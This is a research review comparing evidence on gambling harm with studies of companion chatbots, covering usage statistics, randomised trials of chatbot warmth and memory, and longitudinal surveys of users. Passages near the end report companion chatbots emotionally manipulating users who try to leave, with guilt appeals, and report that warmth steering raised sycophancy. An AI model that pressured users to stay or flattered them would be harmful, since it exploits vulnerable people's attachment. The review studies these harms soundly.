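Researchers can study how harm is spread by dividing gamblers into groups by their Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) scores. They can also measure the risk curves that determine what the total consumption model implies for prevention. Kesaite and colleagues found seven studies of these curves.

The results depended on how researchers measured gambling. Five studies mostly found exponential curves, in which risk stays low for light gamblers and then rises steeply. The other two measured gambling on a continuous scale, or adjusted their categories to make one. The first, from Tasmania, found straight lines. The second, which used data from Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, found either straight lines or r-shaped curves, in which risk rises quickly at first and then levels off or declines.

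Some of the exponential curves are probably artefacts of how the charts space their categories. Suppose every day of gambling adds the same amount of risk. A monthly gambler gambles on 12 days a year, a weekly gambler on 52 and a daily gambler on 365. If a chart spaces these categories equally, a straight line will look like a steep upward curve. The two studies that avoided this mistake deserve more weight, although one used a statistical method that reduces the influence of extreme cases and might have flattened its curve.

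Harm can be concentrated among a few gamblers even when the risk curve is a straight line. In a Finnish study that Kesaite and colleagues describe, 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. If harm rose in exact proportion to spending, those 4.2% would bear half of it. When the risk curve is straight, reducing anyone's gambling does some good, but cutting everyone's by the same percentage would help the heaviest gamblers most.

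Spending is also a poor guide to who has a gambling problem. Only 29% of the biggest spenders in the Finnish study were problem gamblers, and more than half of the problem gamblers were not among the biggest spenders. A rich person can easily afford losses that would ruin a poor one. Hours spent with a chatbot may be a similarly poor guide to who is being harmed.

### What chatbot companies have counted

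No one has done a comparable calculation for chatbots. The nearest thing to a count of seriously affected users comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, the company estimated how many of its users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, which gives a rough idea of how many people were involved:

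| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that small measurement differences can change such low rates considerably.

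The first two of these figures measure distress among people who use ChatGPT, though people sometimes cite them as measures of harm from it. In any group of 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal each week. ChatGPT may have made some of these users worse, helped others and made no difference to the rest. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use it, as Browne's group compared gamblers of similar backgrounds.

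The emotional attachment figure comes closer to measuring harm, because OpenAI looked for people who seemed attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But that threshold is high, which creates the opposite problem to the one Delfabbro and King identified. A company that counts only the most serious cases will find that a tiny minority has a problem. It will miss the student who sees friends a little less often, just as a count of problem gamblers leaves out everyone with a PGSI score below 8.

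The weekly figures are also hard to compare with gambling surveys, which ask about the past year. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year must lie between 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, and 7.8%, if different people do each week. Where it falls in that range strongly affects whether a company should think of these users as a small, stable group or as a changing set of people passing through a crisis.

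### What the logs show about emotional use

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs that the user was seeking support or treating ChatGPT as a friend. The researchers also surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence.

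This resembles the concentration of spending among gamblers, and it could encourage a company to focus on its heaviest users. But an emotional conversation is not in itself a harm. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a bereavement every night for a month would produce many emotional cues and might be better off for it. The link between heavy use and dependence could also arise because people who are already dependent use the product more.

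Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* in June 2025. The study started from about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as affective, meaning the user wanted something like counselling, coaching, relationship advice or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Users tended to sound slightly more positive towards the end of these conversations, though Anthropic acknowledged that this did not show a lasting benefit.

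Because Anthropic counted conversations and not people, the 2.9% of conversations could come from a few users who confide in Claude constantly or from many who do so occasionally. The first would favour targeted prevention, and the second would strengthen the case for changing the product for everyone. An analysis of single conversations also cannot detect dependence, which develops over many of them.

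Both companies studied general chatbots, which most people use for work, study or information. The low rates they found are therefore weak evidence about Replika or Character.ai, whose users come for company or roleplay. Companies also choose which categories to count and when to publish the results, and outsiders cannot check the figures without access to the conversations.

### Surveys of companion use

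Surveys can reach people regardless of which product they use. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's November 2026 article *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

Gallup's figure of a third of young people is compatible with Anthropic's half a percent because the two measure different things. Gallup counted anyone who had used AI this way, even if only once, while Anthropic measured the share of traffic on one service that was about companionship. Gallup's respondents were also young, and they could have been thinking of any chatbot.

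The survey found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. This is equally consistent with vulnerable people being drawn to AI companions and with companions making people lonely, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The survey is, however, evidence against the common view that companion users have no friends. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users. A company that looked only for friendless young people would therefore miss most young companion users. It would not necessarily miss most of the harm, because not every user is harmed.

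### The Reddit study

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure harm using 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about chatbots and companions. They had a language model pick out 8,207 exchanges with AI companions that people described in the posts. The model then identified the companion's role in each exchange, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, along with any benefits, harms and signs of addiction.

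Signs that the chatbot had disrupted someone's life were more common in exchanges where it acted as a "coach" (25%) or "guardian" (19%) than in those where it acted as a romantic partner. Exchanges with romantic partners more often showed changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). If these differences are real, rules that apply only to romantic companions would miss some of the disruption. But people may turn to a chatbot for coaching because their lives are already in disorder.

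The study cannot show how common any harm is. The researchers acknowledge that people who post about their companions are likely to be unusually involved with them or to have had a very good or very bad experience. For the Character.ai community, they used only posts with a popularity score above 25, which probably made the sample even more dramatic. They also counted exchanges, not people, so one prolific poster could appear many times.

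The study's threshold for harm is very low. One user wrote that after sending a picture of a burrito to an AI boyfriend, they were blushing and "completely distracted at work". The researchers give this as an example of a harm and two signs of addiction. By this standard, a text message from a new human boyfriend would often count as harmful too. The model extracted 10,852 harms and 11,245 benefits, on average more than one of each per exchange.

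The most common sign of addiction, using the chatbot to change one's mood, has a similar weakness. It covers anybody who talks to a companion to cheer up, which is an intended use of companions. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the model's labels for harms and 80% of its labels for signs of addiction. This shows that the model applied the definitions much as people would, but it does not show that the definitions identify people who are worse off.

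### What a calculation for chatbots would need

To repeat the Victorian calculation, researchers would first need a validated scale of harm from chatbots. Gambling research suggests that developing one will take time. Gambling researchers relied for years on the PGSI, which mixes symptoms of addiction with their consequences, but they now have several scales of harm. Browne, Rawat and colleagues tested a 20-item successor to the ten-item screen against people's quality of life. *The Gambling Harm Measure* (Gooding, Allami and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival scale, which Delfabbro co-authored.

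A chatbot scale could easily repeat the PGSI's mistake. Asking users whether they miss their companion when they are offline measures attachment, which may or may not harm them. It would be better to ask whether they have lost sleep, neglected their work or stopped seeing a friend because of the chatbot. Such ordinary problems may also be a better guide than catastrophes to how badly someone is affected, because many people with severe problems have not suffered a catastrophe. In a study of Indigenous Australian gamblers, household arguments over gambling affected 44.7% of problem gamblers and 0.9% of non-problem gamblers, while separation or divorce affected only 21.5% of problem gamblers.

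The scale would also have to allow for benefits. Gambling checklists cover only harm, but a chatbot may disrupt a user's sleep and relieve their loneliness in the same week. Measuring overall quality of life, as the 2022 gambling study did, would capture both, but it would still miss the effects on partners, parents and friends. In Victoria, other people's gambling accounted for about 14% of the total harm.

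Researchers would also need to sample the whole population at random, including people who do not use chatbots, and ask them about every product they use. The survey would have to be very large. Suppose that 0.15% of users are severely dependent and lose 0.3 of their quality of life, while another 10% are mildly affected. The mildly affected group would bear as much total harm as the severely dependent group if each member lost just 0.0045.

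That is slightly less than the loss that Browne's group estimated for low-risk gamblers and could not distinguish from zero. To detect it reliably with the same method, researchers would need more than ten times that study's sample of 2,603 gamblers. Chatbot companies could easily reach that many people by inviting a random sample of users to fill in a questionnaire and, with consent, linking the answers to usage records. They would still need an outside survey to compare users with people who do not use their products.

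## Randomised experiments on product features

Randomised experiments can separate a chatbot's effects on lonely users from what those users were like before they started, which surveys cannot do. If researchers randomly assign people to an affectionate or a reserved chatbot, lonely people should be about equally common in both groups, so any later difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the chatbot. Researchers can also test whether that difference is larger among vulnerable people, which would be an interaction effect. So far they have much better evidence about average effects than about interactions.

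### Slot machines and roulette

Modern slot machines let players bet on many lines at once. Someone who stakes 75 credits and gets 30 back has lost 45, but the machine plays the sounds and animations of a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 11 studies of the feature and found that players who encountered it more often generally overestimated how much they were winning.

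Sound seems to do much to disguise losses as wins. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* reports an experiment in which winning sounds made players overestimate their wins even more. When Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, gave disguised losses a negative sound instead, players' pauses after them became more like their pauses after ordinary losses.

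The speed of a game can also affect self-control. Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self control even among non problem gamblers* (2020) describes an experiment in which 50 regular, non-problem gamblers played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. They had to avoid pressing a button whenever a certain colour appeared, and they were significantly worse at this when the game was fast, though they felt in control throughout. This is a problem for the Reno model, because players who don't notice they are losing control have little reason to use a self-control tool. But the experiment measured mistaken button presses, which are very different from gambling away the rent.

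A speed limit can also reduce spending. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2023) gave people £4 to bet on online roulette and slowed the game to one spin a minute for some of them. According to CQUniversity, 1,002 British roulette players took part. Those with the slower game spent less.

In *The Effects of Sensory Feedback on Simulated Online Slot Machine Gambling*, more elaborate celebrations of wins made people spin faster but did not affect the size of their bets.

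Newall, Hayes and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message* that the betting industry's slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop" had no credible protective effect on sports bets or online roulette in a 2022 experiment. They then tested its replacement, "take time to think", on 2,278 online gamblers, who each earned £5 that they could keep or bet on roulette. One group saw no message, another saw the new slogan on the screen throughout, and a third also had to close a pop-up with the same words before playing. The message made no credible difference to the share of the money people bet, how fast they played, how many spins they made or whether they asked for information about help.

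The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a six-percentage-point change in the share of money bet, but it may have missed a smaller benefit. The two slogans and the speed limit all reach every player, but only the speed limit had a clear effect, so population-wide prevention can fail if it leaves the product unchanged.

### What a few minutes of gambling can show

Short experiments can show that a feature changes what people believe or do within minutes, even if they have no gambling problem, but not that it puts anyone in debt. Participants in the "take time to think" trial took 8.5 minutes on average to finish the whole task, and they were betting money they had just earned by typing in a few codes. A warning that has no effect when £5 is at stake might work on someone about to bet a month's wages, or one that works at £5 might fail at the higher stake.

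Some trials are even further from real gambling. In the *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial 2025* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, asked 4,532 adults to place hypothetical bets and say what they intended to do to protect themselves.

The same organisation has found that promising ideas can fail outside the laboratory. *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report*, by Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, summarises the organisation's four years of gambling research. In a simulation, monthly summaries of people's gambling cut the average amount bet per round from £3.00 to between £2.79 and £2.95, depending on the design. When the team sent messages through a real bank's app to encourage customers to use its gambling controls, customers engaged with the messages but did not change their behaviour.

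Gambling experiments are also a poor guide to interaction effects because they seldom include many problem gamblers. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes experiments in which faster machines excited problem gamblers and other players to a similar degree, but one of those experiments included only ten problem gamblers. The evidence on disguised losses is mixed. Problem gamblers had a stronger preference than other players for games with disguised losses, but Barton and colleagues also found some signs that these games aroused problem gamblers less.

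The clearest interaction between user risk and product design comes from a trial of banking tools. Collerton and colleagues report that people at lower risk did better when they could choose between blocking all gambling payments and setting a spending limit, while people at higher risk did better when offered only the block. If that result is right, no single design is best for everyone.

However, such findings often fail to hold up. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which a pop-up message slowed down players who were losing but not those who were winning. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes another with almost the reverse result, in which warnings restrained players who were winning but had no effect on those who were losing.

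### A four-week trial of relationship-seeking behaviour

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on a chatbot feature so far, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal calculations outsiders can change, and trained a "steering vector" for it, which is a fixed list of numbers they can add to or subtract from those calculations. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, more humorous and readier to claim feelings and confide in the user, while subtracting it makes the model formal and distant.

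The trial set the steering vector's strength with a multiplier, λ, at levels of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unaltered. Users can talk a chatbot out of a simpler instruction to "be friendly", but the steering vector resists this. In a preliminary study of 297 people, participants perceived more relationship-seeking behaviour at each higher level of λ, and the model remained coherent.

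The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's level of relationship-seeking behaviour, whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

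The main results compare the two levels above zero, here called the warm versions, with the two below it, the cold versions:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
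| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But sadness at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, increased in every group, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Addiction researchers distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the two had started to diverge.

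Repeated use seems to matter. A single session with a warm version of a chatbot had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparing the two trials provides weaker evidence than comparing groups within each trial.

The researchers also used a measure that did not rely on participants reporting their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time and earned no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% did so. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session. People with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so the evidence that warmth causes attachment rests mainly on questionnaires.

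### Why the dose and the feature matter

Attachment, engagement and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 chatbot models and estimated that the typical one released in 2025 behaved like their model at a level of about 0.3, already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

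For a company that wants to reduce attachment, the results favour less warmth than was typical in 2025, but they also suggest that a chatbot can be too cold. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other levels.

Memory, which critics of companion chatbots often single out, had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. But memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and had no effect on emotional or social health. It did make people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. On this evidence, simulated affection is a better target than memory, at least during the first month. Memory may matter more after a year, when the chatbot has more to remember.

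The setting that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% when the setting was at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People may have become attached because the chatbot claimed to have feelings, or because it kept telling them they were right. A company could remove either behaviour and keep the other, but the trial does not show which change would help more.

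### The number needed to harm

Averages can hide strong reactions in a few people, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant changed over the month. In that time, 23.0% came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder at the end of each week's conversations. The researchers call this a sign of "dependency formation".

To express how much the warm versions added to this pattern, they used the number needed to harm. This is the number of people who must have an exposure for one additional person to be affected:

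number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

Compared with cold versions, warm versions led to one extra case for every 23 people, or about 4.3 per 100. The difference between personal and political conversations was the same. People who had both a warm version and personal conversations had one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9.1 per 100, compared with people who had neither.

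The effect is smaller than these figures suggest. The reported odds ratios imply that about 21 in 100 people given a cold version showed the pattern, compared with about 25 in 100 given a warm one. Most people who showed it with a warm version would presumably have shown it with a cold one too.

The pattern is also far from a clinical diagnosis. A person shows it if their liking trends down and their sadness trends up, however slightly, so a man whose liking falls from 80 to 78 while his sadness rises from 10 to 12 counts. Because the warm versions were more appealing at the start, they also had further to fall, so some of the extra cases would have appeared even if warmth had no effect on sadness. At the end of the month, people still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones.

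The effect of the warm versions is also uncertain because of chance. With about 800 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests the true effect could be anywhere from almost no extra cases to about eight per 100 people. The evidence is statistically stronger for warmth and personal conversations combined, which is also closer to how people use companion chatbots.

### What an average of zero can hide

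Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact before and after the month. The warm versions made no difference to emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. They slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this effect faded. So a few minutes a day with a warm chatbot did not noticeably change the average adult's emotional health. This counts against people who claim that simulated affection quickly harms most users, and against companies that defend it as good for them.

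People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy conversations helped and that the personal ones did no harm.

An average effect of zero is compatible with serious harm to a few users. If a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, well within the trial's margin of error.

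To find such a group, researchers would have to test whether the effect depended on how people were doing at the start. Kirk and colleagues report no such test in their main text. Their results held when they adjusted for age, income, disability and attitudes to AI. But adjusting for a characteristic only removes its influence on the average, and does not show whether the chatbot affects people with that characteristic differently.

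The researchers measured loneliness and depression before the first conversation, so their data allow a proper test of whether product features affect vulnerable users differently. If a quarter of participants counted as vulnerable, the trial could reliably detect a difference in effect of about 0.17 standard deviations in emotional health, judging by its reported margin of error. Finding no difference would also be valuable.

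### Replika and word games

One small trial did divide its participants by vulnerability. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Unlike the trial of warm and cold chatbots, this one compares using a companion with doing something else.

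Among the 155 people who finished the study, Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with friends and family. Its users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

Guingrich and Graziano then split the 78 chatbot users into a vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on their mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism at the start of the study. The vulnerable users did not report a significantly greater impact on their social lives.

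Vulnerability may still matter, because the trial was too small to detect modest effects reliably. With groups of 31 and 47, the standard error of the difference between them is √(1/31 + 1/47), or about 0.23 standard deviations. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.65 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium to large effect.

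Even that estimate is optimistic, because vulnerable people might report more impact from any new daily activity. A test for an interaction therefore has to subtract the difference between vulnerable and other word-game players. If the word-game group has a similar proportion of vulnerable people, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect rises to about 0.9 standard deviations. In general, when half the participants are vulnerable, a trial needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, it needs 16 times as many.

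The outcome measure could also hide an interaction, because it recorded how strongly people thought the chatbot had affected their social lives, regardless of whether the effect was good or bad. If Replika had helped less vulnerable users as much as it harmed vulnerable ones, both groups would have had the same scores.

Another result suggests that some people may be more susceptible. Participants who most wanted company at the start were more inclined to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it as humanlike reported more impact on their relationships, mostly for the better. Loneliness seems similar to wanting company, but it did not predict how humanlike Replika seemed. A company that screened for loneliness might therefore pick out the wrong people.

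But nobody randomly assigned people to see Replika as humanlike, and part of the pattern may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Word-game players who attributed thoughts and feelings to the games also reported more impact on their relationships, though the link was weaker than for Replika and was clear only in the first of the three weekly surveys.

### Who carried on afterwards

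Four weeks after the trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued. Only 22% of the Replika group (14 of 65) had, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for most people who try them.

The trial is weaker evidence about dependence. Its participants had not gone looking for a companion. Six of the 65 were still using Replika at the follow-up, but the trial does not show whether they were enjoying it or struggling to stop. The share of people who continue is a poor measure of danger, because a daily habit such as playing Wordle can be harmless. A low share does not show that a product is safe either, since most people who try a slot machine do not develop a gambling problem.

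### Differences in time and topic

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which shares several authors with the OpenAI and MIT study of ChatGPT conversations. As Guingrich and Graziano describe it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

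Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the same would have happened without one. People who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence, but these associations were small. Time spent was not randomly assigned, so this part of the trial is no better than a survey at separating cause from effect. Lonely people may, for example, have used ChatGPT more because they had more free time.

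The summary by Guingrich and Graziano does not mention any difference in effect between vulnerable users and others. Such a difference would be hard to establish in any case, because the study had no group without a chatbot. If the people who were loneliest at the start had ended up the most dependent, researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had affected them more than it affected others, or whether they would have come to depend on something else.

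### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

A manipulative farewell is easier to define and remove than relationship-seeking behaviour, because it happens at one moment rather than throughout a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit that found emotional manipulation on five major companion platforms when users tried to leave. One companion appealed to the user's guilt by saying, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist.

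De Freitas and colleagues also tested such tactics in experiments with members of the general public, and found that they significantly increased engagement after users tried to leave. Supporters of population-wide prevention need this kind of evidence, because it shows that the tactics affect ordinary people. But the experiments measured whether people stayed, not whether staying harmed them. Some may have stayed out of politeness or to tell the chatbot off.

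The experiments do not settle whether vulnerable people react more strongly, though De Freitas expects that they do. The theory is that a companion chatbot first becomes a source of comfort and then, by acting hurt, makes the user want to look after it. Leaving then means losing that comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help, so people who are more attached should find the tactics harder to resist. Adolescents may be especially susceptible, as may older people who have lost family or pets.

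Researchers could test this prediction. De Freitas proposes increasing some users' attachment, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversations, and then checking whether guilt appeals keep those users chatting longer. Results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that personalisation would be a poor choice, because memory had so little effect, and that several weeks of conversation with a moderately warm chatbot would work better. If the prediction is right, experiments on people who have just met a chatbot underestimate the effect of guilt appeals on someone who has used a companion for a year.

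Removing these farewells from every conversation is probably worthwhile even without that answer. Users would lose little, since a companion can be warm without begging them to stay.

Removing the warmth itself is much harder to justify, because experiments have found that companions have benefits. De Freitas summarises randomised studies in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube videos. The relief continued over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In another experiment, texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had already met briefly face to face. Companions can evidently provide short-term comfort, but none of these experiments shows whether people who need it every day are better off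 after a year.

### The people who take part

Participants in these trials differ from the people in the reported tragedies, some of whom were teenagers. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses, and limited conversations to a few minutes on weekdays. Participants could report harm with an on-screen button, but they used it only for technical problems. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot alone for most of the night has no such protection.

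Paying participants and limiting their time could bias the results in either direction. Payment keeps people talking who would otherwise have got bored and left, which may make chatbots look less appealing than they are to people who choose them. The time limit prevents anyone from spending four hours a night with the chatbot, which may make chatbots look safer than they are.

The trials are also far too small to measure rare, serious harms. If an event happens to nobody in a group of *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. So even if none of the roughly 2,000 people in the four-week trial came to serious harm, the true rate could be up to 0.15% a month, or 150,000 people a month in a product with 100 million users. Even in a trial large enough to rule out such a rate, it would be unethical to assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that pleads with its users to stay.

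## Studies that follow users over time

Researchers can study people who chose a companion chatbot for themselves by surveying them repeatedly over months or years. This also helps show whether loneliness or mental illness came before or after heavy use. Without random assignment, though, researchers have to account for reverse causation, and more people drop out the longer a study runs.

### Why timing and dropout matter

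Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on loneliness but appeals more to lonely people. In a town of 1,000 adults, 300 are lonely, and a third of them try the chatbot, compared with a tenth of the other 700. The chatbot then has 170 users, of whom 59% are lonely, compared with 24% of non-users. In a survey, the chatbot would appear to more than double the risk of loneliness, but this is reverse causation, because loneliness led people to the chatbot.

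Lonely people might also seek out the chatbot and then become lonelier because of it. To separate the two effects, researchers can survey the same people at least twice and fit a pair of equations:

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier loneliness

If *b* is positive, heavy users tend to become lonelier than light users who started out equally lonely. If *d* is positive, lonely people tend to increase their use. Both can be positive. A positive *b* does not prove that the chatbot caused the loneliness, because something the researchers did not measure, such as a long illness, could lead to both heavy use and loneliness.

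Dropout can distort the results too. Suppose 40 of 100 users become lonelier over a year. If only a quarter of those 40 answer the second survey, compared with three-quarters of the other 60, the researchers will hear from 55 people, 10 of whom have become lonelier. They will report a rate of 18% instead of 40%. Dropout can also make the rate look too high, since people who have made new friends may delete the app and ignore the survey.

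### Two Canadian gambling cohorts

Gambling researchers have followed people for longer. *Predicting future harm from gambling over a five-year period* (Currie, Hodgins and colleagues, 2021) combined data from two research teams' repeated surveys of 3,432 adults in Ontario and 780 in Alberta between 2006 and 2011. Only 4% of the Ontario participants dropped out, compared with 24% in Alberta. Both teams recruited extra people who gambled a lot or seemed likely to develop problems.

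Everyone in the analysis had gambled in the past year, but nobody was a problem gambler at the start. The researchers defined problem gambling as a score of 5 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), instead of the usual 8. They recorded when each person first reported moderate harm, meaning at least two of seven consequences such as guilt, borrowing money to gamble or betting more than they could afford.

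Survival analysis compares how quickly different groups experience an event such as harm, and expresses the difference as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.6 means that, among people who have not yet been harmed, those with a risk factor are 60% more likely to be harmed in the next short period than similar people without it.

| Risk factor | Hazard ratio, Ontario | Hazard ratio, Alberta |
|---|---|---|
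| Mental disorder at the start | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Playing gaming machines or casino games | 1.8 | 1.3, not distinguishable from no effect |
| Each low-risk limit exceeded at the start | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Stressful events and mistaken beliefs about gambling also predicted harm in both cohorts. Alcohol and drug disorders did not predict harm after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

The low-risk limits came from earlier research, and a person exceeded a limit by gambling eight or more times a month, spending at least C$75 a month, or spending at least 1.7% of household income. Currie and colleagues conclude that having a mental disorder mattered more than the number of limits exceeded. But their ratios compare having a disorder with exceeding a single limit. Exceeding all three would roughly double the risk, which is more than a mental disorder added in either cohort. So the study gives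 no clear reason to put either the person or the behaviour first.

In Ontario, 17% of people who exceeded all three limits experienced moderate harm within five years, compared with 5% of those who stayed below all of them. The figures for Alberta were 15% and 4%. These differences are large, but more than four-fifths of the people who exceeded all three limits did not experience moderate harm.

The limits also miss many people who come to harm. Of every 100 gamblers in the Ontario cohort, 43 stayed below every limit and 14 exceeded them all, so each group had about two cases. In Alberta, where 63 stayed below every limit and only 6 exceeded them all, the first group had almost three times as many cases as the second. Gamblers who stay below every limit would probably account for an even larger share of cases in the general population, because both cohorts contained unusually many heavy gamblers.

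The limits therefore seem more useful as advice for everyone than for predicting who will be harmed. Currie and colleagues reach a similar view and favour publicising safe spending limits. They also cite a Tasmanian study in which a different set of limits predicted harm much better. The odds of later harm were 6 to 21 times higher among people who exceeded those limits.

Reverse causation remains possible even in the Canadian study. The study excluded problem gamblers at the start but kept people with milder symptoms. For some of them, heavy spending may have been an early sign that they were already losing control. People also choose their games, so the higher risk among machine players does not prove that machines are more harmful.

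### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest comparable study of a companion service. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them responded again after an average of 12 months. Participants reported how intensively they used chatbots, whether they used them for company and how freely they confided in them. They also answered six questions about wellbeing, including loneliness and satisfaction with life.

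Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first. But this indirect link between early use and later wellbeing was very weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would have wellbeing only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Early use had no other detectable link with later wellbeing.

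Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but their estimates suggest that it explains less than a third. For intensity of use, the part of the link explained by human contact is about −0.02 standard deviations, and the rest is −0.06. The −0.06 estimate is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the true value is zero.

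The study also cannot show that chatbots displaced human contact, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. A woman whose best friend moved away might then have started talking to a chatbot every night. She would report heavy use, little human contact and low wellbeing, just as she would if the chatbot had come first. The researchers also did not test whether people with low wellbeing at the start went on to use chatbots more, which is the *d* in the second equation.

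They did check whether their results depended on when they measured use, by simulating people's use between the two surveys. The link with wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as simulated use moved closer to people's use at the first survey. This would be expected if wellbeing is linked mainly to current use, whichever causes the other.

### Who disappeared from the study

Nearly 63% of the Character.AI users did not complete the second survey. Most had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not contact them. Of the roughly 480 people still active there, more than 90% came back. This is reassuring, because leaving a survey website may have little to do with chatbots.

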